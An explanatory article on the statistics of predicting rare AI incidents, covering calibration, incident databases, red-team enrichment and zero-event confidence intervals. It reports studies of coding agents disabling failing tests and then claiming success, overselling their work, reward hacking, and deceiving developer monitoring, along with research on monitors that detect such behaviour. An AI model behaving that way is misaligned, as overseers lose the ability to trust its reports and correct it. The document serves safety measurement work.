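# Predicting Rare AI Incidents from Few Observed Events

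## What is being predicted, and from what

Predicting rare AI incidents means using measurements taken beforehand to estimate how likely an AI system is to do harm in use. An incident is a harm or near harm in real use in which an AI system is implicated. The measurements, or warning signs, include safety test scores, readings from automated monitors and features of the system's behavior during a task. Developers want these estimates when they decide whether to release a model, or which of its actions a person should check. But there are few confirmed incidents, and methods that work well on thousands of cases can give badly misleading estimates when there are only a dozen.

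A hypothetical company runs a coding agent, a language model that writes and executes software with little supervision. Its safety team draws 1,200 transcripts at random from one month of use. Auditors read them all and confirm serious misbehaviour in 12, such as disabling a failing test and then reporting success. For every transcript, the team also has ten candidate warning signs, including the session length, an automated monitor's output and whether the agent edited a test file. The team wants a risk score that gives the chance of misbehaviour in each new transcript, so that auditors can read the riskiest ones first.

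Each of the 12 is an event, meaning one occurrence of the outcome the team wants to predict. Test failures also count as events if they are what someone is predicting. The base rate is the share of cases in the population of interest in which the event occurs, here 12 in 1,200, or 1%. These figures are invented, but real ones are similar. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions, which a language model judged against written rubrics. Of the sessions from a public dataset, 1.9% contained severe cases of an agent weakening review of its work without permission, and 1.8% severe cases of an agent overselling what it had done.

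### Three prediction tasks

The team doesn't need a risk score to say how often its agent misbehaves. It can already calculate that rate from a count of events and a count of opportunities, both from the population of interest. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues similarly forecast rates for OpenAI models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviours per 100,000 turns. Such an estimate doesn't use warning signs, but it depends heavily on which conversations are chosen.

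*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut. It found reward hacking, which is getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 82.5% on one family of tasks and 16.3% on another. These rates are valid for baited tasks but should not be carried over to ordinary use. Incident databases have a worse problem, since they usually don't record how many opportunities there were for an incident.

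Predicting *which* transcript or model will produce the event is a different task from estimating its rate. It requires warning signs measured on both events and non-events, and it can succeed even when the rate is unknown. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 agent transcripts for its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). Given one reward-hacking run and one benign run, the best automated monitor gave the hacking run the higher score about 96% of the time. But METR had found its natural examples by searching for keywords and anomalous scores, and had prompted models to produce others, so it warns against using the frequency of positive labels to estimate the base rate. Conversely, if the coding team gave every transcript a risk of 1%, it would be right on average, but the scores wouldn't help an auditor decide which transcripts to read.

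A release to millions of users raises a further question: how bad is the worst case among far more queries than anyone has tested? Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the elicitation probability, the chance that one given query makes a model produce the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it by running the same query many times. From it they define several quantities that sound alike. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the $n$ queries, each asked once, produces the behaviour:

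$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$. Suppose there are 1,000 queries and each has an elicitation probability of 0.1%. The worst-query risk is then 0.1%. With the threshold at 1%, the behaviour frequency is zero. The aggregate risk is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. A developer who published only one of these numbers could make the same model look safe or alarming without saying anything false.

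The coding team's score belongs to the second task. It may sort next month's transcripts well but be of little use for predicting the worst thing the agent will do in ten million sessions.

### Units of prediction

A prediction also needs a unit, the thing in which the event either happens or does not. The unit can be a response, a conversation, a deployment (one model in use in one product or organisation), a model or a company. The same events give different rates depending on the unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.01% of messages contained such signs. Quoting the first figure as a rate per message would overstate that rate by a factor of seven.

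The choice of unit also determines the sample size, and larger units leave fewer cases. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a test of whether monitors can find reward hacks in the logs of AI agents doing machine-learning research. It contains 60,468 commands, of which 1,312 are hacks, but the commands come from only 169 runs. One run supplies 383 of the hacks (29%), while the median run has one. Commands within a run share a task, an agent and usually a plan, so the 383 hacks are closer to one independent observation than to 383.

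HackBench has 169 events and no non-events if the unit is the run, and a sample size of two if the unit is the model. It has no non-events because Li and colleagues included only runs with a hack, which they had inserted themselves in 128 cases. This suits their purpose of locating hacks, but nobody could learn from the dataset which runs are clean.

The coding team's sample size also depends on what it is predicting. It has 1,200 cases and 12 events for predicting which transcript will contain an event, but only one case for predicting which company will have an incident, however many transcripts it audits. How to count events is also open to dispute. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an unresolved question.

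The unit of prediction depends on the decision that the prediction will inform. In *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) advise medical researchers to define the population, outcome, setting, user and decision before working with any data. The team's user is an auditor with limited hours who must choose which transcripts to review, so its unit is the transcript. A manager deciding whether to release a new version would need the model as the unit, and a different dataset.

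### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is the standard tool for turning warning signs into a risk, and doctors rely on it widely. One example is the CRASH calculator for brain injuries. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies the calculator to a hypothetical 54-year-old and gets a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months.

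The method works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 90% to odds of 9. The coding team's base rate of 12 events to 1,188 non-events gives odds of 0.0101. For rare events, odds and probability are almost the same number.

Now suppose the 1,200 transcripts divide up as follows on one warning sign, whether the agent edited a test file.

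| | Misbehaviour | No misbehaviour | Risk | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a test file | 6 | 194 | 3.0% | 0.0309 |
| Did not | 6 | 994 | 0.6% | 0.0060 |

The odds ratio is the first odds divided by the second, about 5.1. Editing a test file goes with roughly five times the odds of misbehaviour. (It need not cause any of it.) Logistic regression writes this on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots+\beta_kx_k$$

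Here $p$ is the risk for one transcript and each $x$ is the value of one warning sign, for instance 1 if the agent edited a test file and 0 if it did not. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the log odds when every $x$ is zero. With this one sign in the model, it is $\ln(6/994)=-5.11$. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the logarithm of the odds ratio, 1.63. For a transcript with an edited test file the sum is $-3.48$. To get back to a probability,

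$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k)}}$$

which gives 3.0%, as in the table. The logarithm keeps every predicted risk between 0 and 1, and it makes the effects of several signs multiply. If a second sign doubled the odds, a transcript with both would have odds of about 0.062, a risk of 5.8%.

With one yes-or-no sign, anyone can read the coefficients off the table. With ten signs, a computer searches for the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. Each coefficient except the intercept is a predictor parameter, a value estimated from the data. A yes-or-no sign needs one parameter, and a sign with four categories needs three. If each of the team's ten signs needs only one, the team's 12 events amount to 1.2 events per parameter, far fewer than medical sample-size formulas require.

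### Ranking cases and getting the risk right

A risk score can be judged on two separate qualities, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks events above non-events. It is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. (METR's 96% is an AUC of 0.96.) Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten transcripts with a predicted risk of 10% should contain misbehaviour.

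Suppose the team tries its finished score on 1,000 new transcripts, 10 of which contain misbehaviour. The score gives each of those 10 a risk of 10% and each of the other 990 a risk of 0.001%. The event has the higher score in all 9,900 pairs of an event and a non-event, so the ranking is perfect and the AUC is 1. But the predicted risks add up to about one event when there were ten, so overall they are too low by a factor of about ten. Among the transcripts given a risk of 10%, the observed frequency of misbehaviour was 100%.

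Whether this matters depends on how the team uses the score. Auditors who read the ten highest-scoring transcripts will find all ten events, but if a person reviews only transcripts scored above 20%, all ten will be missed. The AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 1 if every risk were divided by a thousand.

The same thing happens with real models, in milder form. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two British models for ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on two million patients. Framingham ranked patients slightly better, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the customary treatment threshold of 20%, Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment,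 nearly twice the 110 that QRISK2 would select.

Developers can often repair a model's calibration after training if they have the right data. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a nine-feature logistic regression that estimates whether a tool-using AI agent's plan is unsafe. A second fitting step, which maps the raw scores to better probabilities, cut the model's calibration error by a factor of about 6.5. However, all 428 cases were synthetic, so the predicted risks match the share of unsafe plans in that benchmark, and there is no reason to expect the same share in real traffic.

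### Why medicine is the comparison

Medicine has worked on the coding team's problem for decades. It often has to predict rare outcomes from many candidate predictors. Overestimating risk leads to needless treatment, and underestimating it leads to missed treatment. AI monitoring involves the same problem, and the serious events can be even rarer. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them deliberately provoked by the company's red team (staff who try to make a model misbehave), and no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

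Medicine has also produced enough prediction models to show what usually goes wrong with them. Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimate that nearly 250,000 articles developing such models had appeared by 2024. Of the 109 regression-based articles in their sample, 80% reported discrimination, but only 28% reported calibration and 13% included an external validation, which tests the finished model on data from another time or setting. Riley and colleagues cite a review of 606 Covid-19 models that rated 545 at high risk of bias. Medicine is therefore worth copying mostly for what its statisticians learned from these failures.

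The failure they warn about most often in small datasets is overfitting, which means fitting a model to chance patterns in one dataset, so that its predictions on new cases are too extreme or simply wrong. Suppose all ten of the coding team's warning signs were worthless, each turning up in 20% of transcripts whether or not the agent misbehaved. Each sign should then appear in two or three of the 12 events. But about 7% of the time a sign will appear in five or more by luck, and will seem to nearly triple the odds of misbehaviour. With ten independent signs, the chance that at least one looks this good is 53%. A logistic regression would give that sign a large coefficient, and the effect would be gone in next month's data. Riley and colleagues demonstrate overfitting in a simulation with one genuine predictor and ten that were pure noise. In small samples, the estimated risk for the same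 person could be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on which sample was used to fit the model. Their smallest sample had 50 people, about half of whom had the event, so even that sample had about twice as many events as the team has. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that with a small dataset it can be reasonable to build no model at all.

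## What incident databases and red-team results leave out

The coding team drew its 1,200 transcripts at random, so it knows how many contained misbehaviour and how many did not. Most public evidence about AI failures comes instead from incidents that somebody noticed and wrote about, or from failures that testers provoked on purpose. Incident lists leave out the uses in which nothing went wrong. Red-team tests don't cover ordinary use, where failures are much less common.

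### How three databases collect cases

Editors compile the AI Incident Database by hand. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other document, and an editor either attaches it to an existing incident or opens a new record. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, an editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

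In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents supported by 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 records added between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618. Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 listed 108.

The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is almost fully automatic. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels each remaining group an incident (actual harm), a hazard (harm that could plausibly follow) or unrelated. The individual articles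 then go through the same process, and the group takes the most common label among them. Another model checks whether the new entry matches any of the ten most similar existing entries. In early December 2026 the monitor held about 19,672 incidents and hazards, up from OECD's mid-September total of 17,629, or about 25 new entries a day. The AI Incident Database added fewer than two a day over the summer.

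MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label each one by risk domain, cause, severity of harm and several other categories. About half of the incidents are labeled "intentional", and only 2% happened before deployment.

### What counts as one event

Sidhu and colleagues compare the main definitions. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms. An OECD incident requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act also requires actual harm, mostly of a more severe kind, such as a death, an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, is narrower still. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control,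 harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The deception clause requires no harm, but it excludes tests designed to elicit the behaviour.

Suppose the coding agent runs on a model that SB 53 covers and has a bad month, all of which becomes public. Read literally, the definitions give these counts:

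| What the agent did | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the records of three customers in the same way | 3 or 1 | 3 | 3 if the damage is serious | 0 |
| Began deleting a fourth customer's records until an engineer cut its access | 1 | 0 (hazard) | 0 | 0 |
| Began deleting a fifth customer's records until its own permission check stopped it | 0 | 0 (hazard) | 0 | 0 |
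| Deceived its developer's monitoring in internal use, harming nobody but materially raising catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 (hazard) | 0 | 1 |
| Did the same in a test designed to provoke it | 0 | 0 (hazard at most) | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4 or 2** | **3** | **3 or 0** | **1** |

The AI Incident Database and SB 53 have no cases in common here, so a risk model trained on one set of labels would learn nothing about the other.

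Part of the spread comes from different definitions of a near miss. Atherton and McGregor count a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, so the engineer's intervention qualifies but the permission check does not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a looser definition, covering any event that could have caused harm but did not. That would add the permission check to the total, and arguably the deceived monitor too.

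Repeated failures explain the rest. An editor may file the three deletions as one incident with two variants (repeats with the same system, a similar cause and similar harm) or give each its own record. Among the database's newest records, two Florida scams that used AI-generated pictures of missing dogs have a record each, while the messaging platform Discord's wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users has one. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) raise the same problem in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Their example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which could count as one incident or as one for every family that the authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused of fraud.

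The OECD's monitor has the opposite tendency. It is likely to list articles published more than four days after an event as a separate entry, so a long court case could appear several times. On 12 September 2026 the monitor listed two hazards for what looks like one piece of news, a call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down AI development.

### Why a list of incidents is not a risk

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and Abraham and colleagues agree that a raw count mixes three quantities. As a formula, roughly,

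$$N=E\times h\times q$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded incidents, $E$ is exposure (the number of sessions, miles or decisions in which harm could have occurred), $h$ is the frequency of harm per unit of exposure, and $q$ is the share of harms that reach the database. The risk is $h$. The database contains only $N$.

Comparing the risk of two products from incident records requires knowing how much each is used and what share of its harms is recorded. Suppose product A appears in 40 records over 100 million sessions, and product B in 10 records over 5 million. A has four times as many records, but its recorded rate is 0.4 incidents per million sessions, compared with 2 for B. If journalists pick up one in ten of A's harms but one in a hundred of B's, the true rates are 4 per million for A and 200 for B, which makes B fifty times as dangerous per session.

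Incident databases leave out exposure, meaning how much a technology is used. Aviation measures it in passenger miles, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*. Within AI, self-driving cars come closest to this, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision and publishes the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues used those miles as the exposure for 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They had no comparable measure for deepfakes, so they used the number of stars that programmers had given eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with older stars counting for less. They also corrected for media attention and for reporting delays, which averaged 170 days for the cars. Even so, they judged their statistical pipeline inadequate for determining risk and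 recommended that a panel of experts interpret its output.

A more modest aim is to estimate whether $h$ is rising or falling. Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods, because a reporting share that stays the same cancels out:

$$\frac{h_2}{h_1}=\frac{N_2/N_1}{E_2/E_1}$$

Mengesha and colleagues' own case study shows how easily $q$ can change. They searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm in US users who came to them for support. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one death, and twelve for 2025, a sixfold increase. But the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, at least a 5,000-fold increase. Six were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were composites, one of them based on figures that OpenAI had published about its users. OpenAI's decision to publish those figures changed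 the count of harms far more than any plausible change in chatbots could. Mengesha and colleagues therefore treat recorded harms only as a lower bound and estimate the total from other sources. They decline to give an estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred.

Even a perfect exposure figure would give only an average rate, with no way to tell dangerous sessions from safe ones. In the coding team's data, six of the 12 misbehaving transcripts had an edited test file, compared with 194 of the 1,188 clean ones, or 16%. Editing test files is a warning sign only because it was less common in the clean transcripts, and the team could not have known this if it had kept only the 12 misbehaving ones. Similarly, the MIT tracker's finding that deepfake video generators are the most common type of system in the database does not show whether they are riskier than other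 systems or just more widely used and reported.

### Reporting bias and machine labels

Which incidents enter a database depends on who notices them. Two large analyses from late 2026 describe different gaps. *Whose Risks Count?*, which covers 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, points to harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. These harms rarely produce a single event that a journalist or court could describe.

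The companies that run the systems see far more than journalists do, but they have a reason to keep quiet. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that a frank internal account of how a product hurt someone may become evidence in a lawsuit. A company that keeps a careful incident log could look worse in court than one that keeps no log.

Media attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI brings more reports into the AI Incident Database, while familiar failures stop being news and are reported less. It gives no measurement, but suggests that under-reporting is probably much the stronger effect. An estimate reported by Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, gives an idea of the scale of under-reporting. In early 2026 xAI's chatbot Grok was producing an estimated 6,700 sexualised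 images an hour, about four times the number of records in the whole database that summer.

OECD (2026) reports that the number of AI incidents is rising while their share of all AI-related news events stays stable. This is a useful check on the idea that AI is suddenly causing more trouble, but it compares incidents with news coverage, not with how much people use AI. If use has grown faster than coverage, a stable share could be consistent with a falling risk per use, or with a rising risk that reporters increasingly ignore.

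Where editors choose to look also affects the totals. After noticing reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the summer's 148 new records concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Language models also introduce errors. The OECD defines an incident as involving actual harm, but its monitor labelled a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident even though bank staff and police had stopped it before the victim lost any money. Of the 17 entries at the top of the monitor's list in early December 2026, eight were hazards, including an investor's warning about human extinction and a fund launched by a cryptocurrency exchange. The monitor's total of 19,672 includes such entries, so it is not a count of harms. Even a low error rate can add many false entries,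 because the OECD's models screen about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and the monitor gains only about 25 entries. Wrongly admitting 1% of the events would create ten false entries a day.

MIT says that its labelling tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is good enough for sorting thousands of reports by topic, though Booth noted in January 2026 that nobody had fully validated the tool. Even accurate labels would not correct for bias in which incidents are listed.

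Researchers can at least bound the bias. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds that widen as the assumed share of unreported incidents grows. In the example of products A and B, B's recorded rate per session was five times A's. If the share of incidents reported could be anywhere from 1% to 100% for each product, B's true rate could be anywhere from a twentieth of A's to 500 times A's. The paper also suggests getting denominators from deploying companies' audit data and near-miss logs.

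### A forecast of incident counts

In January 2026 a hackathon team published a forecast of how fast the AI Incident Database would grow. The team fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to yearly totals from the 1990s to 2025. In such a model the expected count grows by a constant factor each year. The team allowed for a change around 2021, when the records began to climb steeply. A model with one such hinge can be written

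$$\ln\lambda_t=a+bt+c\,\max(0,\,t-2021)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the expected number of incidents in year $t$. The yearly growth factor is $e^{b}$ before the hinge and $e^{b+c}$ after it. The team gave recent years extra weight and scaled up the incomplete total for 2025. A separate logistic regression split the totals into types of risk. To get 90% prediction intervals, the team ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions.

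The team forecast that yearly incidents would reach 6 to 11 times their current number by 2030, or growth of 43% to 62% a year for five years. To test the method, the team predicted the totals for 2022 to 2024 using only earlier years, and compared the results with a baseline that carried the recent average forward. The model did not beat the baseline every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. This is weak evidence because a baseline without growth is easy to beat during a surge, and the growth rate after 2021 was estimated from about five yearly totals. The team also used the errors from this test to set the width of its intervals, so it had no data left to check whether they contain the true total nine times out of ten.

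The Poisson model also assumes that incidents arrive independently. If so, the count in a quarter with 148 expected records would typically vary by about 12 (the square root of 148) in either direction. Atherton's search of the Kosovan press alone produced at least 15 records. The hackathon team mentions that one person had compiled half the reports in the database, and it correctly describes its result as a forecast of *recorded* incidents. The forecast might help the database's editors plan their workload, but it could come true because AI does more harm, because more people use it, or because a donor pays for more editors.

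### Red-team results as an enriched sample

Red-team results do have a denominator, since testers know how many attempts they made. But the attempts are attacks, so the failure rate, like the rates on *BAITBENCH*'s baited tasks, doesn't carry over to ordinary use. Researchers may still be able to build a risk model from such results, because medical researchers have long learned from samples that deliberately over-represent the sick. In a case-control study, they compare the past exposures of people who have a rare disease with those of a sample of people who don't.

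The coding team could save work in the same way. Suppose it keeps all 12 misbehaving transcripts and a random tenth of the 1,188 clean ones. On average that leaves 19.4 clean transcripts with an edited test file and 99.4 without. The odds ratio is $(6/19.4)/(6/99.4)$, or 5.1, the same as in the full data. Only the intercept changes, from $-5.11$ to $\ln(6/99.4)=-2.81$, because discarding nine-tenths of the non-events multiplies all the odds by ten. Subtracting $\ln 10=2.30$ restores the original value.

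King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the general correction, which they recommend to political scientists who study rare events such as wars:

$$\beta_0=\hat\beta_0-\ln\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\right)\left(\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right)\right]$$

Here $\hat\beta_0$ is the intercept estimated from the enriched sample, $\bar y$ is the share of events in that sample, and $\tau$ is the base rate in the population where the model will be used. The other coefficients do not change.

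For example, a developer might train a detector on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The detector gives a new response a score of 0.9, which corresponds to odds of 9. With $\bar y=0.5$, the second fraction equals 1. If one response in 10,000 is harmful in real use, the first fraction is $0.9999/0.0001=9{,}999$. The corrected odds are $9/9{,}999$, so the response has about a 0.09% chance of being harmful, not 90%. This is nine times the base rate, but reviewers would still have to read about 1,100 such responses, on average, to find a harmful one.

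The correction lowers every log odds by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking and matters only to someone who acts on the risk itself. It requires a value for $\tau$, which can't be estimated from an enriched sample. If the base rate were one in 1,000, the same score of 0.9 would mean a risk of about 0.9%, ten times higher. At these low rates, an error in $\tau$ changes every predicted risk by almost the same proportion. Incident databases can't provide $\tau$ because they lack denominators. A random audit like the coding team's can provide an estimate, but one based on a handful of events is imprecise.

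### When the correction fails

The correction is valid only if selection into the sample depends on nothing but the outcome. For a case with warning signs $x$,

$$\text{odds in the sample}=\text{odds in use}\times\frac{P(\text{selected}\mid\text{event},x)}{P(\text{selected}\mid\text{non-event},x)}$$

If the fraction on the right is the same for every $x$, it only shifts the intercept. If it varies with $x$, it also distorts the coefficients, and adjusting the intercept cannot correct them.

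Suppose the coding team has no random audit and looks for misbehaviour mainly in transcripts with an edited test file. It finds all six events there but only two of the six in the other transcripts. It compares these eight events with the same random tenth of clean transcripts. The odds ratio is now $(6/19.4)/(2/99.4)$, or 15.4, which is three times the true value. Even if the team knows the true base rate of 1% and corrects the intercept, it estimates a risk of 4.4% for transcripts with an edited test file and 0.3% for the rest. The true figures are 3.0% and 0.6%. The average is still right, but the model underestimates the risk by half for the transcripts that the team searched less thoroughly.

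Red-team cases often break the condition in this way because testers look where they expect to find something. They drop approaches that fail and try many variations of those that work, so the successful cases share features that reflect the testers more than the model. METR's search for natural examples using keywords and anomalous scores had a similar effect, because a monitor that relies on the same clues will do better on METR's examples than on events nobody knew how to search for.

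The problem gets worse if the failures come from a red team and the non-events from ordinary traffic. Attack prompts tend to be longer and stranger than ordinary requests, and to use more role-play. A detector trained on that mixture can get an excellent AUC just by recognising attack prompts. It would then give a low score to the event that matters most, an agent doing something harmful during a routine task.

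A failure planted in a red-team test may not follow the same warning signs as a spontaneous one. King and Zeng's formula corrects for how many events are in the sample, but it assumes that the events are of the same kind in testing and in use. An agent that takes a shortcut planted in a test may show none of the hesitation or concealment that precedes a shortcut it finds by itself.

A team can correct for selecting transcripts by their warning signs if every transcript had some chance of selection and the team recorded that chance. For example, if the coding team reads every transcript that its monitor flags and a random 5% of the rest, it can count each randomly chosen transcript 20 times in the regression, so that the weighted sample resembles the full month. An attack prompt that no customer would ever send has no such selection probability, so it can't be weighted this way.

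## What a few events say about how often something happens

A random audit avoids the selection problems of incident databases and red-team tests, but its result still depends on which transcripts happen to be drawn. The coding team found 12 misbehaving transcripts among 1,200, and a different 1,200 from the same month could easily have contained 8 or 17. This sampling variation affects even the simplest estimate, a rate that uses no warning signs, and the relative uncertainty grows as the count nears zero.

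### No failures in 1,000 trials

Suppose the team tries a new version of its agent on 1,000 tasks typical of ordinary use, and nothing goes wrong. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If each task fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in $n$ tasks is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

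$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three says that if an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%. If the agent then handles ten million similar tasks, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures.

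Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read about new keyhole operations with no complications. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that refuses them all could still have a failure rate as high as 0.57% on prompts of that kind. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of refusing all 520, and a model with half that rate would have a 77% chance, so a test with no failures hardly helps to tell the two apart.

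By the same rule, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure happens less than once in a million uses. Few developers can run that many trials for every kind of harm, so Jones and colleagues use extreme-value statistics to extrapolate from smaller tests.

People often wrongly use the upper limit as a best estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance that applies the rule to side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale, with the number of trial patients as $n$. For a drug tested on 3,000 people, this guidance would put the frequency of such a side effect at one in 1,000, even if the true frequency were one in a million.

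In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest $2/(5n)$ as a best estimate of the risk after zero events in $n$ trials. In one of their examples, a hospital where the risk of a preventable death from sepsis is 1% changes its procedures and then has no such deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%, while their formula gives 0.8%, which they take as a sign of improvement. That conclusion is too strong, because if the risk were still 1%, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no preventable deaths among 50 patients.

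### Exact intervals

Once there is at least one event, the rate has a lower limit above zero as well as an upper one. The standard exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval. For $x$ events in $n$ trials, the lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which $x$ or more events would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $x$ or fewer would:

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025$$

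Solved with software, these equations give an interval of 0.52% to 1.74% for the coding team's 12 events in 1,200 transcripts. With no events, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is $1-0.025^{1/n}$, as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes in a discussion of language-model comparisons. This upper limit is about $3.7/n$, which is higher than the rule of three gives because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

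When events are rare and exposure is large, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same answer and needs only the count. The limits for the expected number of events are

$$\mu_L=\tfrac12\,\chi^2_{0.025,\,2x},\qquad\mu_U=\tfrac12\,\chi^2_{0.975,\,2x+2}$$

where $\chi^2_{q,d}$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom stays below with probability $q$. With $x=0$, the lower limit is zero. Dividing by the exposure turns these limits into rates.

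| Events observed | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | – |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 7 |
| 12 | 6.2 to 21.0 | 3.4 |

Three events in a million uses are compatible with a true rate from 0.6 to 8.8 per million. With three events in a billion uses, the top of the range would still be about fourteen times the bottom, because the relative uncertainty depends on the number of events. A developer with a lot of traffic can therefore still know very little about the size of a rare risk.

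### Why the usual error bars fail

Most published error bars come from a normal approximation. The estimated rate is $\hat p=x/n$, and the 95% interval is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach for language-model tests with many questions. It works well for a model that answers 70% of 5,000 questions correctly. But for three failures in a million uses, it gives an interval from $-0.4$ to 6.4 per million, although a rate can't be negative. For zero failures, the interval runs from zero to zero even after only 20 trials, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, has the same problem because resampling zeros produces only zeros.

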